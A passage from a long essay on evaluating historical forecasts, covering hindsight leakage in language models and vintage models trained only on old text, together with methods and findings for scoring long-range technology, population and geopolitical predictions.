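that is, when the forecasts vary together with the unpredictable part. To test for it, they gave a model transcripts of company earnings calls from September to November 2019 and asked what risks each firm faced in 2020. The term "COVID-19", which did not yet exist, appeared in 6.8 per cent of the answers. They also asked a model to pick the winners of very close elections to the US House of Representatives from the candidates' biographies, and it was right 70 to 80 per cent of the time. Telling the model not to use later information did not remove the leak. Deleting company names did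 not reliably help either, because a model could still identify the firm in 70 per cent of cases.

*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) likewise reports that telling a modern model to behave as if its knowledge stopped earlier is unreliable, especially when the later knowledge is only causally linked to the question. This affects anyone who asks a chatbot how readers in 1900 took Watkins's prediction of pneumatic tubes. To stand in for a past reader, a model must not know the outcome, though it needs that knowledge to grade old forecasts.

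In 2025, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens tested whether a modern model could at least write like the past. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o passages from 1905 to 1914 books and asked it to continue them in the same style. A second program, trained to date prose, estimated when each continuation was written. The researchers compared these estimates with those for the real books, using a measure that is zero when two distributions match. GPT-4o scored 0.310 after one example and 0.350 after twenty, so more examples did not help. A small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914 scored 0.006, and a version of GPT-4o mini fine-tuned (trained further) on period passages scored 0.002.

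Human experts were harder to fool. They saw four answers to the same question and had to pick the one that came from a real period source. They chose the real passage 56 per cent of the time, the fine-tuned model's answer 30 per cent, and the two unmodified models' answers a combined 14 per cent. Random guessing would have picked the real passage 25 per cent of the time. The fine-tuned model therefore imitated period sources fairly well, though specialists could often tell the difference.

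Newer models write much better period prose. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. When GPT-6 Astra had to write for a given date, a program that dates prose placed its answers about four years off on average. But when a passage had to fit a particular author or setting, the best model scored 71.7, on a scale where genuine period answers average 90. The models made the presentist error of exaggerating what seems odd about the past to modern readers, filling dialogue with "thee" and "thou" and making women too pious. Better style would not rule out hindsight, because a model can write convincing prose of 1884 and still draw on what happened in 1914.

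### Models that learn only from old text

The alternative is to train a model without any later text. A group in Zurich and Cologne did this with Ranke-4B, a family of models named after the historian Leopold von Ranke. Each model has four billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) report in *A Language Model from 1913* that the group trained the family on 80 billion tokens, or word fragments, with cut-off dates from 1913 to 1946. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue in *History LLMs* that commercial models, by contrast, "cannot forget", and compare them to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement who cannot un-know the war that followed.

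The larger talkie model has 13 billion parameters. Its developers collected 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. They chose that date because works of that age are out of copyright in the United States. To make the model conversational, they trained it further on question-and-answer pairs drawn from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge its replies, and finished with practice conversations between talkie and another Claude model. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) acknowledges that this gives talkie some modern habits, such as the website-style numbered lists in one early version's replies.

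The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie's answer about 2026 described a Europe of a billion people, covered in iron railways, with steamships linking London and New York in ten days. Its answer about a second world war was that "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", though a spark might still set off a conflagration.

Talkie's ten-day Atlantic crossing for 2026 is slower than the service already running at its cut-off, since the fastest liners took about five days by 1930. The historian Benjamin Breen, who tried talkie before its release, explains why in Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* He asked 100 copies of the model what year it was, and the median answer was about 1860. One reply named James Buchanan as president and Abraham Lincoln as his likely successor. The training text spans the whole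 nineteenth century, and the manuals used to train it for conversation pull its replies further back, so an answer quoted as a view from 1930 may reflect the 1860s instead.

Levine and colleagues also used talkie to calculate how improbable the wording was in nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. Improbability rose for events after 1930, particularly those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This pattern suggests that the cut-off largely works. It is weaker evidence about foresight, because a description can be improbable just because it uses words that entered the language later.

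### How later text gets in

Some later text reached talkie despite a filter. An earlier, smaller version named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed New Deal laws, and the released model has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later text can get through because library catalogues sometimes misdate books, and an old book may carry a modern introduction or footnotes. The newest software for turning page images into text can also insert modern facts, so talkie's makers used older software and accepted more misspellings. Göttlich wrote on Hacker News (2025) that the Ranke-4B team drops documents with doubtful dates and uses the latest date when a document has several possible ones.

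Luo and colleagues traced leaks in their own model, TypewriterLM, which has a 1913 cut-off but produced answers about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. The catalogue listed some journals under the year the series began, so later volumes were dated too early. The team then questioned several period models about 1,744 events. On a lenient standard, the conversational version of talkie gave correct information about 0.9 per cent of events after its cut-off. On a strict standard, it could correctly describe only 34.5 per cent of events before the cut-off. Because it failed to produce so much of what it should contain, it may also contain later facts that the questions did not bring out.

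Sarkar and Vafa describe a subtler way for later information to enter a collection. Even if every document predates the cut-off, someone may have chosen the documents knowing what happened next. Period models depend on the books that libraries kept and later scanned, so the selection effects that distort anthologies of old predictions may also distort them.

### What a simulated reader is evidence of

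*The Archive is Not a Toy* (Polay, Farr and Jack, 2026) objects that talkie's corpus is probably dominated by white, male and elite writers, and that the chat window encourages users to mistake its output for the past itself. In one of the paper's examples, talkie answered that it would not let a Black professor teach its child. Many people printed similar opinions at the time, but the answer doesn't show how many others disagreed, as Black readers in 1930 would have. Breen found the same narrowness when he asked 70 copies of talkie about themselves. Most answered as men, many of them in London, with occupations such as physician, journalist and gentleman.

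A simulated reader is therefore evidence of which words and ideas commonly went together in the printed English its makers could collect. It cannot show what a particular person or most people believed, and fluency does not make its answers more trustworthy. Breen thinks such models offer new ways to approach the sources but cannot replace them, which seems right for old predictions too. Someone reading Watkins could ask a period model whether "hello girl" was an ordinary phrase, or what people usually associated with pneumatic tubes, and then check the answer in newspapers from 1900.

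To do that, the researcher would need to know which texts the model was trained on. If they included the Ladies' Home Journal for December 1900, the model might treat Watkins's predictions as ordinary because it had learned them from his article. Polay and colleagues complained in July 2026 that talkie's makers had not released its training data, so an outside researcher cannot rule this out.

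## How to judge whether an imagined future came true

Grading an old forecast means comparing it with the outcome, which can tempt the grader to stretch the forecast or the facts until they match. Careful scorers therefore extract the statement, decide whether anyone can assess it, and fix a rule for settling it before they look for the facts and give a grade. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied roughly these steps to several hundred old forecasts for Open Philanthropy and published the rules and the analysts' reasons, so outsiders can dispute individual grades.

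### From a sentence to a grade

One sentence can contain several forecasts, as Watkins's prediction about cooked meals did. Mullins's analysts split sentences like this and graded each part. Splitting is fairer to an author who was partly right, but it changes the totals, because a paragraph split into ten claims counts ten times as much as one scored as a single claim.

The analysts kept a forecast only if it had a clear time frame of at least ten years, was old enough to check, came from an identifiable method and used specific enough language. They used a lexicon to interpret common vague words, defining "few" as three, "soon" as one to five years and "significant" as more than 15 per cent. They treated statements with "will", "likely" or "probably" as forecasts that the event would happen, and excluded those with "may", "could" or "perhaps". A lexicon helps two graders agree, but it doesn't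 establish what an author meant by "soon". Reading "probably" as "will" also discards the little that the author said about confidence.

The next step is to write a resolution rule, which states in advance what would count as the forecast coming true. For some forecasts the rule can be very simple. A 1972 forecast put the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million (ppm) by 2000. The scorer only has to choose a set of measurements, and an obvious choice is the annual average at Mauna Loa in Hawaii, which NOAA (2024), the US oceans and atmosphere agency, publishes. The average was 369.71 ppm in 2000, 379.98 in 2005 and 382.09 in 2006. The level therefore arrived five years late if the scorer rounds to the nearest whole number, and six years late otherwise.

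In 1964, a panel of experts forecast that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use for retrieving information between 1971 and 1991. In his 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser asks what "wide access" means. Computer networks grew steadily from the late 1960s, so the decade in which the forecast came true depends on whether the phrase means thousands, millions or billions of people. A scorer can pick one of these numbers, but that choice then decides the grade. It is safer to grade the forecast under every reasonable reading and call it true or false only if the grade is the same under all of them.

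Mullins's analysts looked for at least two independent sources, asked experts when sources conflicted, and took the average when two sources gave slightly different years for an event. But official statistics seldom match the wording of an old forecast. A 1977 report forecast that the automobile's share of the energy used in transport would fall to 40 per cent by 2000. The analyst found figures for road transport as a whole, counted buses and trucks as automobiles, and marked the forecast as "not realized at all" because the share was about 67 per cent in 2012. Including buses and trucks can only raise the share, so the forecast may have been more accurate for cars than this grade suggests.

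Recording how much guesswork went into each grade helps guard against misjudging forecasts. Mullins's analysts did this on a five-point scale, from "all interpretation" to "no interpretation", and a senior analyst reviewed their work. They also learned to question their reading of a forecast if it seemed to describe something that already existed at the time. The 1964 panel expected soldiers to have a lightweight, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, but the bazooka had existed since 1942, so the analysts thought they had probably misunderstood the panel.

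### Happening, and happening on time

Realisation means the forecast event has happened, whether or not on time. Success, in Mullins's scheme, means it happened close enough to the forecast date. Both depend on exactly what was forecast, and the most common confusion is between a thing existing and being in common use. In Mullins's example, a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 came true, because engineers had built some by then, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by 2010 did not.

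At least one entry in the ledger confuses availability with widespread use. The 1964 panel forecast that "personality-control drugs" would be widely used and widely accepted in 1984. The analyst narrowed the phrase to mood stabilisers and dated the event to 1961, when France registered lithium. Registration in one country shows only that the drug was available there. The forecast is therefore recorded as a failure because the event came 23 years early, while a rule based on widespread use would have given a later date and perhaps a success.

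To decide what is close enough, Mullins allowed 30 per cent of the horizon on either side of the forecast date. If someone made a forecast in year M for year F, and the event happened in year A, the forecast succeeded when

|A − F| ≤ 0.3 × (F − M)

A forecast made in 1990 about 2000 has a horizon of ten years and an allowance of three, so its window runs from 1997 to 2003. A forecast made in 1967 about 2000 has a horizon of 33 years and an allowance of 9.9, so its window runs from about 1990 to 2010. If the forecaster gave a range of dates, Mullins used that range as the window.

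The signed temporal error is the actual date minus the forecast date (A − F), so it is negative if the event came early and positive if it came late. The absolute temporal error is the same number without its sign. Scorers need both because if one event came ten years early and another ten years late, the average signed error is zero but the average absolute error is ten years. The table applies the rule to five entries from the ledger and, using NOAA's figures, to the carbon dioxide forecast.

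| Forecast | Made | For | Window | Happened | Signed error (years) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World population of 4.3 billion | 1964 | 1984 | 1978–1990 | 1979 | −5 | Success |
| Worldwide satellite relay system | 1964 | 1984 | 1978–1990 | 1969 | −15 | Realised, but a failure |
| Permanent base on the Moon | 1964 | 1984 | 1978–1990 | Not yet | None | Failure |
| World population of 6.4 billion | 1967 | 2000 | 1990–2010 | 2004 | +4 | Success |
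| Gross world product of $10.9 trillion | 1967 | 2000 | 1990–2010 | 1980 | −20 | Realised, but a failure |
| Carbon dioxide at 380 ppm | 1972 | 2000 | 1992–2008 | 2006 | +6 | Success |

The Moon base is more than forty years late, but it has no temporal error because there is no actual date to compare with the forecast. An average of temporal errors therefore leaves out the most over-optimistic forecasts. Anyone who quotes such an average should also give the share of forecasts that have not come true.

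Muehlhauser objects in the Open Philanthropy review that Mullins treats every forecast as a claim about when something will first happen, which leads to strange verdicts. The 1964 panel forecast a population of 4.3 billion for 1984. The population passed that level in 1979, within the window allowed for the forecast, so the forecast counts as a success, although the 1984 population was several hundred million higher than the panel had expected. A planner responsible for feeding everyone in 1984 would have cared more about that shortfall than about the five-year error in timing. For quantities like population, it makes more sense to compare the forecast level with the actual level on the date named.

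The analysts recorded that the entry for world product needed no interpretation, but the result depends on which year's dollars the forecast used. American prices more than doubled between 1965 and 1980, so if Kahn and Wiener were counting in 1965 dollars, the world economy had not reached their figure by 1980 and the error of minus twenty years is wrong.

### Why the wider window favours long forecasts

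Counting the forecast year itself, the 30 per cent rule gives a ten-year forecast a window of seven years and a 33-year forecast a window of almost 21. A longer window is easier to hit by luck. To estimate how much easier, Mullins imagined an event that is equally likely to happen in any year of a 59-year span. If H is the horizon in years, the chance that the event falls inside the window is

(1 + 0.6H) / 59

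This comes to 12 per cent for a ten-year forecast and 35 per cent for a 33-year one, so a person who knew nothing could nearly triple their success rate by choosing more distant dates. If long and short forecasts succeeded equally often under this rule, the long ones would have beaten chance by less.

A scorer could reasonably allow a wider window around the predicted date for longer forecasts, since a three-year miss can ruin a five-year plan but hardly matters to a thirty-year one. Wider windows are easier to hit by chance, however, so pooling forecasts of different lengths into one success rate can mislead. Reporting errors in years, and giving the success rate for each horizon beside the rate expected by chance, avoids this problem.

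Mullins compared success rates with a single chance rate of 21 per cent, the average over horizons from 1 to 36 years. But the study included only forecasts of ten years or more, and averaging the same formula over 10 to 36 years gives 25 per cent. Muehlhauser doesn't find this model of a random guess convincing in any case. One weakness is that the 59-year span comes from the sample itself, as the sum of the longest horizon and the largest error left after the analysts removed outliers. Another is that the model assumes the event will happen at some point in the span, which is nearly certain for a growing population passing a given size but very doubtful for a Moon base. The 30 per cent allowance is also a judgement, as Mullins acknowledges, and raising it to 50 per cent would lift the chance rate from 21 to 33 per cent.

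### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In the best-known scoring exercise, every forecast had the same deadline, so it used no window. In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists a hundred technical innovations they thought very likely in the last third of the twentieth century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts from industry and universities to judge independently how the hundred had turned out.

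The judges scored each forecast on a five-point scale: 1 ("Bingo") for a truly remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 ("Okay") for a good prediction that had come true, 3 for "Not Yet", 4 ("Oops") for a wrong prediction, and 5 for "What?", as in "What were they thinking?" Albright averaged the eight scores and counted a forecast as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. About 45 per cent of the forecasts were accurate by this measure.

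The four best-rated forecasts were cheap high-capacity communication, pervasive use of computers in business, direct satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers with many uses. The four worst were human hibernation for months or years, human hibernation for hours or days, nuclear explosives for jobs such as excavation and mining, and an inexpensive and reasonably effective ground-based defence against ballistic missiles. Albright sorted the hundred forecasts into nine fields. About 80 per cent of those in computers and communication were correct, and no other field did better than about 50 per cent. Albright attributes the difference to trends in capability and cost that were already visible in 1967.

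The pass mark is stricter than it looks. If seven judges gave an innovation a 2, meaning they thought it had arrived, and the eighth gave it a 3, the average would be 2.125 and the forecast would fail. It would pass only if another judge gave it a "Bingo", a rating for predictions that were remarkable as well as right. Muehlhauser notes that the judges agreed most about plain statements, such as the one on satellite broadcasts, and least about ambiguous ones, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit". He concedes that averaging this kind of ranking is technically improper, but guesses that it did not affect the overall picture much.

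Whether 45 per cent is a poor result depends on what Kahn and Wiener expected. They wrote that for each innovation "a responsible opinion can be found to argue a great likelihood" of success before 2000, and added that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of these estimates. Muehlhauser considers two readings. Kahn and Wiener may have expected 90 to 95 of the hundred innovations to happen, or they may have meant that 90 to 95 of them each had a "great likelihood" of happening, which could mean a probability as low as 65 per cent.

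Muehlhauser prefers the stronger reading because Kahn and Wiener follow the hundred with 25 "less likely" possibilities, which they describe as even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". Odds between one to five and five to one correspond to probabilities between about 17 and 83 per cent. If every item on the main list was more likely than every item on this one, Kahn and Wiener must have given each of the hundred a probability above 83 per cent. About 45 were right, which would make the two men grossly overconfident. Muehlhauser compares this with studies of untrained people answering general-knowledge questions, who are right 70 to 80 per cent of the time when they say they are 90 per cent sure.

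Kahn and Wiener put their own agreement in writing, so they can't disown the forecasts by replying that they denied making predictions and that a "responsible opinion" is somebody else's. Their result also falls short on the weaker reading. If they gave ninety of the innovations a 65 per cent chance and the other ten no chance, they should still have expected about 58 to happen. The strict pass mark probably lowered their score by a few points, but hardly by the forty or so that separate the result from the stronger reading. However, the hundred forecasts were not independent of one another. Several rested on optimism about nuclear technology, for example, so a single mistaken assumption could make a group of them fail together.

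Muehlhauser's argument is about calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of forecasts that come true. When forecasters give probabilities, scorers often use the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between each stated probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

B = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. A forecaster who gave each of the hundred innovations a 90 per cent chance would score 0.45 if 45 of them happened, while one who knew nothing and said 50 per cent every time would score 0.25. The Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, which means that forecasters do best, on average, by stating what they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is q but states p expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q.

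### What a careful scorer can repair

In the Open Philanthropy review, Muehlhauser concluded that old long-range forecasts teach little of value, and gave seven reasons. The forecasts are vague, and the facts needed to check them may be missing. Forecasters seldom put a number on their confidence and often had little incentive to be accurate, and scorers usually have no baseline for comparison. Few studies can show which factors made a forecast accurate. The old forecasts may also be unlike the ones a planner has to make now.

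Scorers can often deal with vague forecasts and missing facts. They can drop forecasts that are too vague to judge, and a panel of judges can grade the rest, as Albright's did. Gaps in the figures are often small enough to fill with estimates. For example, a 1980 report forecast that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000. Mullins's analyst found no count for that year, but UN data gave 239 such cities in 1990 and 417 in 2014, so the analyst assumed steady growth and estimated about 313. The true number may differ somewhat, but it's unlikely to be 400.

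A baseline is a simple rival method that shows how hard a forecast was. If a forecast lacks one, it can be added later where someone kept a series of measurements. On the Mauna Loa carbon dioxide figures, a straight line through the averages for 1959 and 1971 reaches about 351 ppm in 2000, which is 18 too low. The 1972 forecast of 380 was 10 too high, so it beat the line, and its author was right to expect the rise to speed up. Kahn and Wiener also forecast that Asia would have 58 per cent of the world's people in 2000, and Mullins's analysts counted this as a success. Asia already had 57 or 58 per cent in 1967, so assuming no change would have worked as well.

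Nobody can build such a baseline for most of the hundred innovations. Measuring how surprising they were would require a 1967 poll of experts on the same list, and no such poll is available. A scorer could ask today's experts to imagine what their predecessors would have said, but Fischhoff's students were bad at this task.

It is also usually impossible to tell how confident forecasters were if they never said. Researchers have proposed inferring probabilities from words such as "likely", but people use these words for widely different degrees of confidence, and Muehlhauser wants more testing before he relies on the method. The case against Kahn and Wiener is possible only because they happened to describe their confidence in two places.

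People who score old forecasts also can't go back and give the forecasters a reason to be accurate. Muehlhauser found that even the most prominent long-range studies seem to have had no plan for anyone to check them, so the forecasters may have cared more about starting a discussion than about being right. It is also hard to tell why one method did better than another. If forecasts from trend lines did better than forecasts from expert panels, the reason might be that people draw trend lines for subjects that are easy to predict. To separate the effect of the method from that of the subject, researchers would have to randomly assign methods to the same questions and wait to see which forecasts came true.

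Planners who make forecasts now can avoid most of these problems by writing down a probability, a rule for deciding whether the forecast came true, and a date for checking. If the event is hard to define exactly, they can name the person who will decide. For example, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus asked whether a disputed kind of nuclear technology would prove effective before 2019. Two named people were to settle the answer, and a panel of three physicists was to break a tie.

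### Grading by machine

Scoring predictions by hand is slow. Arb Research's study of the "Big Three" science-fiction writers took about eight person-weeks, five of them spent collecting the texts. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* (2025), Spicer tested whether a language model could do the rest of the work, using a Toronto newspaper article by Isaac Asimov that Arb had already scored. The model had to extract Asimov's predictions about technology and give each one 2 points if it was clearly right, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if it was clearly wrong.

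Arb's readers had found 14 predictions in the article. The model found 15, including 10 of Arb's 14. It gave 7 of those 10 the same score as Arb, so it matched both the prediction and the score in half of Arb's cases. The four it missed included a space station and a return to the Moon "in force", which Spicer thinks the model had merged with other predictions about space.

These numbers come from one run on one article, and 7 out of 10 is compatible with a true agreement rate of about 40 to 90 per cent. The results also varied between runs: OpenAI's GPT-4o extracted between 6 and 17 predictions from the same text, even with its settings fixed to reduce variation, and OpenAI's o1 extracted between 12 and 17. Spicer had also adjusted the instructions a few times to bring the scores closer to Arb's, so part of the agreement reflects the tuning. A fair test would have used a second article that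 played no part in the adjustments. Spicer did not compute a Brier score and considers it inappropriate for texts like this one, which seems right, since the formula requires probabilities and such texts don't state any.

Karpathy (2025), in *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight*, worked on a much larger scale. In December 2025 he gave ChatGPT 5.1 Thinking all 930 front-page discussions from December 2015, each with its article. According to the project's page, *HN Time Capsule* (2025), the model could also search the web. He asked it to summarise what happened next, name the "most prescient" and "most wrong" comments, and grade individual commenters from A+ to F. The whole job cost about $58 and took about an hour. Karpathy then ranked the commenters by their average grades.

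The low cost removes one excuse for cherry-picking, but Karpathy's instructions had no rule for deciding whether a prediction came true. The model graded people on whole comments, which may mix forecasts with opinions and jokes, and it had no guidance on how to grade predictions that were safe or right for a bad reason. It also had access to the outcome when it graded who had been prescient, which can introduce hindsight bias.

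Neither exercise establishes that a machine's grades are correct. Spicer measured agreement with Arb, whose scores are a matter of opinion, and Karpathy describes no comparison with human graders. Neither tested how well a model finds forecasts that an author only implies, which Spicer lists among the main doubts about using the method more widely. Models have improved a great deal since 2025 and may do better now. Researchers can find out by having people grade a random sample of the same statements under a written rule, without seeing the machine's answers, and then comparing the two sets of grades.

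## What the scored track records show

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared Americans' predictions from those years about new technology and its effects with what followed. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to coming true, a low share given that an undated prediction can count as "on the way" indefinitely. Wise also found that people predicted technologies significantly better than their effects, and that forecasts of no change were about as reliable as forecasts of change. Experts predicted developments in their own subject no better than other people did, and a general technical background helped weakly at best.

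Researchers have since graded other collections, and only some of these findings have held up.

### How often forecasts came true

Mullins started with 17 documents, which Open Philanthropy had chosen for their analytical rigour and relevance to its work. The analysts dropped one, the UN's Brundtland report of 1987, because it only repeated other people's forecasts. The other 16 appeared between 1964 and 2000 and included Kahn and Wiener's *The Year 2000*, the Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth* and the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The analysts found 769 forecasts in them, judged 761 clear enough to assess, and established what had happened for 435. Of these 435, 152 (35 per cent) succeeded, meaning that the event fell within the 30 per cent window around its forecast date.

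The analysts could not score the other 326 because they ran out of time or could not find good enough evidence. If all of those had failed, the success rate for the 761 would be 20 per cent, and if all had succeeded it would be 63 per cent. Neither extreme is likely, but the range is wide, so the 35 per cent describes only the forecasts the analysts could check. For the statistical tests, Mullins also removed 12 forecasts that had missed by more than 23 years. All 12 were failures, so the success rate for the remaining 423 is slightly higher than for all 435 scored forecasts.

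Population forecasts did well compared with the rest of the sample, with 56 of 135 succeeding. Economic forecasts did worst, with 17 of 91 succeeding, and economics was the only subject whose success rate differed reliably from the rest. But more than half of the economic forecasts came from scenario exercises, so Mullins could not tell whether the economy is unusually hard to forecast or scenarios are a poor way to forecast it.

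Kott and Perconti (2018), two researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory, reached a much more favorable result in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They searched for works published between 1990 and 2000 that described warfare in 2020. They chose five, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel by an army intelligence officer, and drew 81 statements from them. Ten senior Army scientists independently judged the statements in the fields they knew. A statement counted as true if a developed country had a tested and qualified system by 2020, someone offered one for sale, or anyone was using one, even experimentally. Judges could give partial credit. Where they disagreed, Kott and Perconti took the prevailing view and gave extra weight to those who knew the field best. The average score was 0.76.

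The scoring rule explains part of that result, because a forecast counts as correct if the technology works somewhere, and armies often develop systems that they never buy in quantity. Scores also don't reflect how hard a forecast was. The 1996 think-tank report, for example, forecast a stealthy cruise missile when the US Air Force already had one in service, the AGM-129. Kott and Perconti were harsh in another respect, because they rewrote "possible if research succeeds" as a plain statement that the technology would be available. They also point out that they did not count the technologies nobody foresaw, which can matter more to an army than a forecast that fails. Their result supports the claim that informed writers in the 1990s could name many systems that somebody would get working within about 25 years. It gives a planner little basis for judging which of those systems would become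 common.

The military forecasts were more accurate about information technology than about hardware. The 38 statements about sensing, command and cyber warfare averaged 0.87, while the 43 about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. Forecasts of weapons that hit targets in direct view averaged only 0.50. Albright's scoring of Kahn and Wiener's innovations showed the same pattern, and a 2013 American study found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies. Three separate samples make this one of the best-supported findings in the field. However, all three cover decades in which computing power became steadily cheaper, so they can't show whether information technology would be easier to forecast in a period without that trend.

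### Experts and trend lines

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye and colleagues, 2013) grew out of an analysis of 300 technology forecasts for the US Department of Defense. The team recorded nine attributes of each forecast and found that only two, the method and the time horizon, had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, were the most accurate. Expert methods, such as panels, produced the highest number of forecasts whose events eventually happened. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when.

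That division of labour would be useful to planners, but the larger study did not support it. Under the 30 per cent rule, quantitative trend analysis succeeded in 48 per cent of cases, looser judgements about trends in 41, computer models in 38, scenarios in 30 and expert panels in 16. Expert panels also did badly at predicting whether a development would happen at all. Of the forecasts that Mullins kept for the statistical tests, about two-thirds of those from trend analysis had come true at some date, early or late, compared with half of those from scenarios and a third of those from expert panels.

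Trend methods, models and scenarios did better than a random guess on an ordinary significance test, but there is no sign that expert panels did. In the trimmed sample, the panels succeeded 17 per cent of the time, against 21 per cent for a random guess. Mullins's summary nevertheless states that every method did better than an uninformed guess. The test behind that statement could not establish it, because Mullins assumed that each method was at least as good as guessing and rejected the assumption only if the results were surprisingly bad. The panels' shortfall was small enough to be due to chance, so Mullins did not reject the assumption for them.

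These comparisons between methods depend heavily on a few documents. Of the 61 forecasts from expert panels, 60 came from the RAND Corporation's 1964 survey by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer. Its panel expected a permanent Moon base by 1984, and a different panel might have been more cautious. Half of the 38 successes for quantitative trends came from one NASA document, *Outlook for Space*. Without it, the method succeeded 19 times in 52, or 37 per cent, about the same as the models. The analysts also had to interpret most of that document's forecasts to a moderate degree before they could grade them. The track records therefore support preferring trend lines to a 1964-style panel, but they are weak evidence against asking experts in general.

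*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) compared experts with other people answering the same questions, which neither of the previous two studies did. It used forecasts that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997. The forecasters estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also answered 40 questions about whether particular borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. Tetlock chose only plausible candidates, because a question about whether Iceland would build a bomb would have been too easy.

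There were 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Tetlock classed people as experts mainly by their own account of their work, which made 4 of the 13 and 11 of the 34 experts on nuclear proliferation, and 9 of the 34 experts on borders. On proliferation, the experts had an average Brier score of 0.034 and the others 0.057, where lower is better. Always answering "no chance" would have scored about 0.08. On borders, the experts scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference that was not significant. Everyone overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons, but the experts did so less, although Tetlock and colleagues had expected experts to exaggerate the dangers they studied.

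The experts' advantage is real in this sample but rests on very few events. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998 and North Korea in 2006, and no other country on the list became a declared nuclear power. Because the same countries appear at several horizons and in both years, those three account for all 10 positive outcomes among the 126. Tetlock and colleagues found that the experts' lead would have been larger if Iran had acquired the bomb before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. They concede that the samples were small, the measure of expertise crude and the time for answering short. The scale had no option between 0 and 10 per cent, and 65 per cent of all the answers were zero.

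Wise's finding that specific expertise makes no difference may therefore hold for inventions and borders but not for every subject. One possible reason is that a country that wants a nuclear bomb usually has to build reactors or enrichment plants years in advance, and specialists know what these look like. Someone deciding whether to pay for a specialist's forecast would need to ask whether the subject has similar early signs, and whether anyone has compared such specialists' forecasts with those of informed outsiders.

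### Looking further ahead

The studies differ on whether accuracy declines as the horizon lengthens. Kott and Perconti report that Fye and colleagues found success rates of 38 or 39 per cent for forecasts of up to ten years and 14 per cent for longer ones. Mullins used the same 30 per cent window and found almost no difference, with rates of 34 per cent for ten-year forecasts, 33 per cent for those of 11 to 20 years and 36 per cent for those beyond 20.

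Part of the conflict disappears after correcting for chance. The window for a correct forecast widens with the horizon, so Mullins's formula for a random guess gives average success rates of about 12, 17 and 31 per cent for the three groups. The forecasters therefore beat chance by 22 percentage points at ten years but by only about 5 beyond twenty. The formula is crude, but its results point in the same direction as those of Fye and colleagues.

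The choice of documents may explain some of the rest of the difference. In Mullins's sample, 47 of the 128 technology forecasts succeeded, or 37 per cent, compared with the 14 per cent that Fye and colleagues found for long horizons. NASA's two reports about space supplied 65 forecasts, of which 34 succeeded. If all 65 counted as technology, 13 of the other 63 technology forecasts succeeded, or 21 per cent, much closer to the earlier study's rate. NASA also has some power to make its forecasts about spacecraft come true, unlike a panel guessing about drugs or weather control.

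Tetlock and colleagues found that errors grew with the horizon in both of their subjects. Each extra year added about 0.002 to the average Brier score on nuclear weapons and 0.005 on borders. In a later reply to commentators, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock's team wrote that the original article undercut the common beliefs that specialists can hardly beat well-informed generalists and that accuracy falls as the horizon lengthens. Their figures undercut the first belief for one subject but support the second for both. Surprisingly, experts could still tell likely from unlikely nuclear powers 25 years ahead, even though their errors had grown.

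A long horizon also tests a forecaster's arithmetic. If an event has the same chance f of happening in each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 1 per cent yearly chance of nuclear war, which compounds to 63.4 per cent over a century. Adding the yearly chances wrongly gives 100 per cent, and averaging them wrongly gives 1 per cent. A planner extending a five-year estimate to 25 years should therefore calculate the longer-term risk rather than assume it is about the same.

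Both studies that used the 30 per cent window found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, but they counted only events that had happened, which in Mullins's trimmed sample meant 236 of 423 forecasts. Among the RAND panel's forecasts that came true, events arrived on average about six years earlier than forecast, which makes the panel look cautious, but two-thirds of its forecasts had not come true. A planner who used these averages to justify adding no time for delay would be ignoring the forecasts that had not come true.

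### The quarrel over futurists

The studies above pool forecasts from many people. There is a livelier argument about individuals known for predicting the future, and it began with a test meant to be fair to them. Holden Karnofsky, then a co-head of Open Philanthropy, was defending forecasts about artificial intelligence and wanted to know whether long-range thinkers had a respectable record. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* describes how he asked Arb Research to examine Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Because all three were famous for their fiction, Arb scored only their non-fiction.

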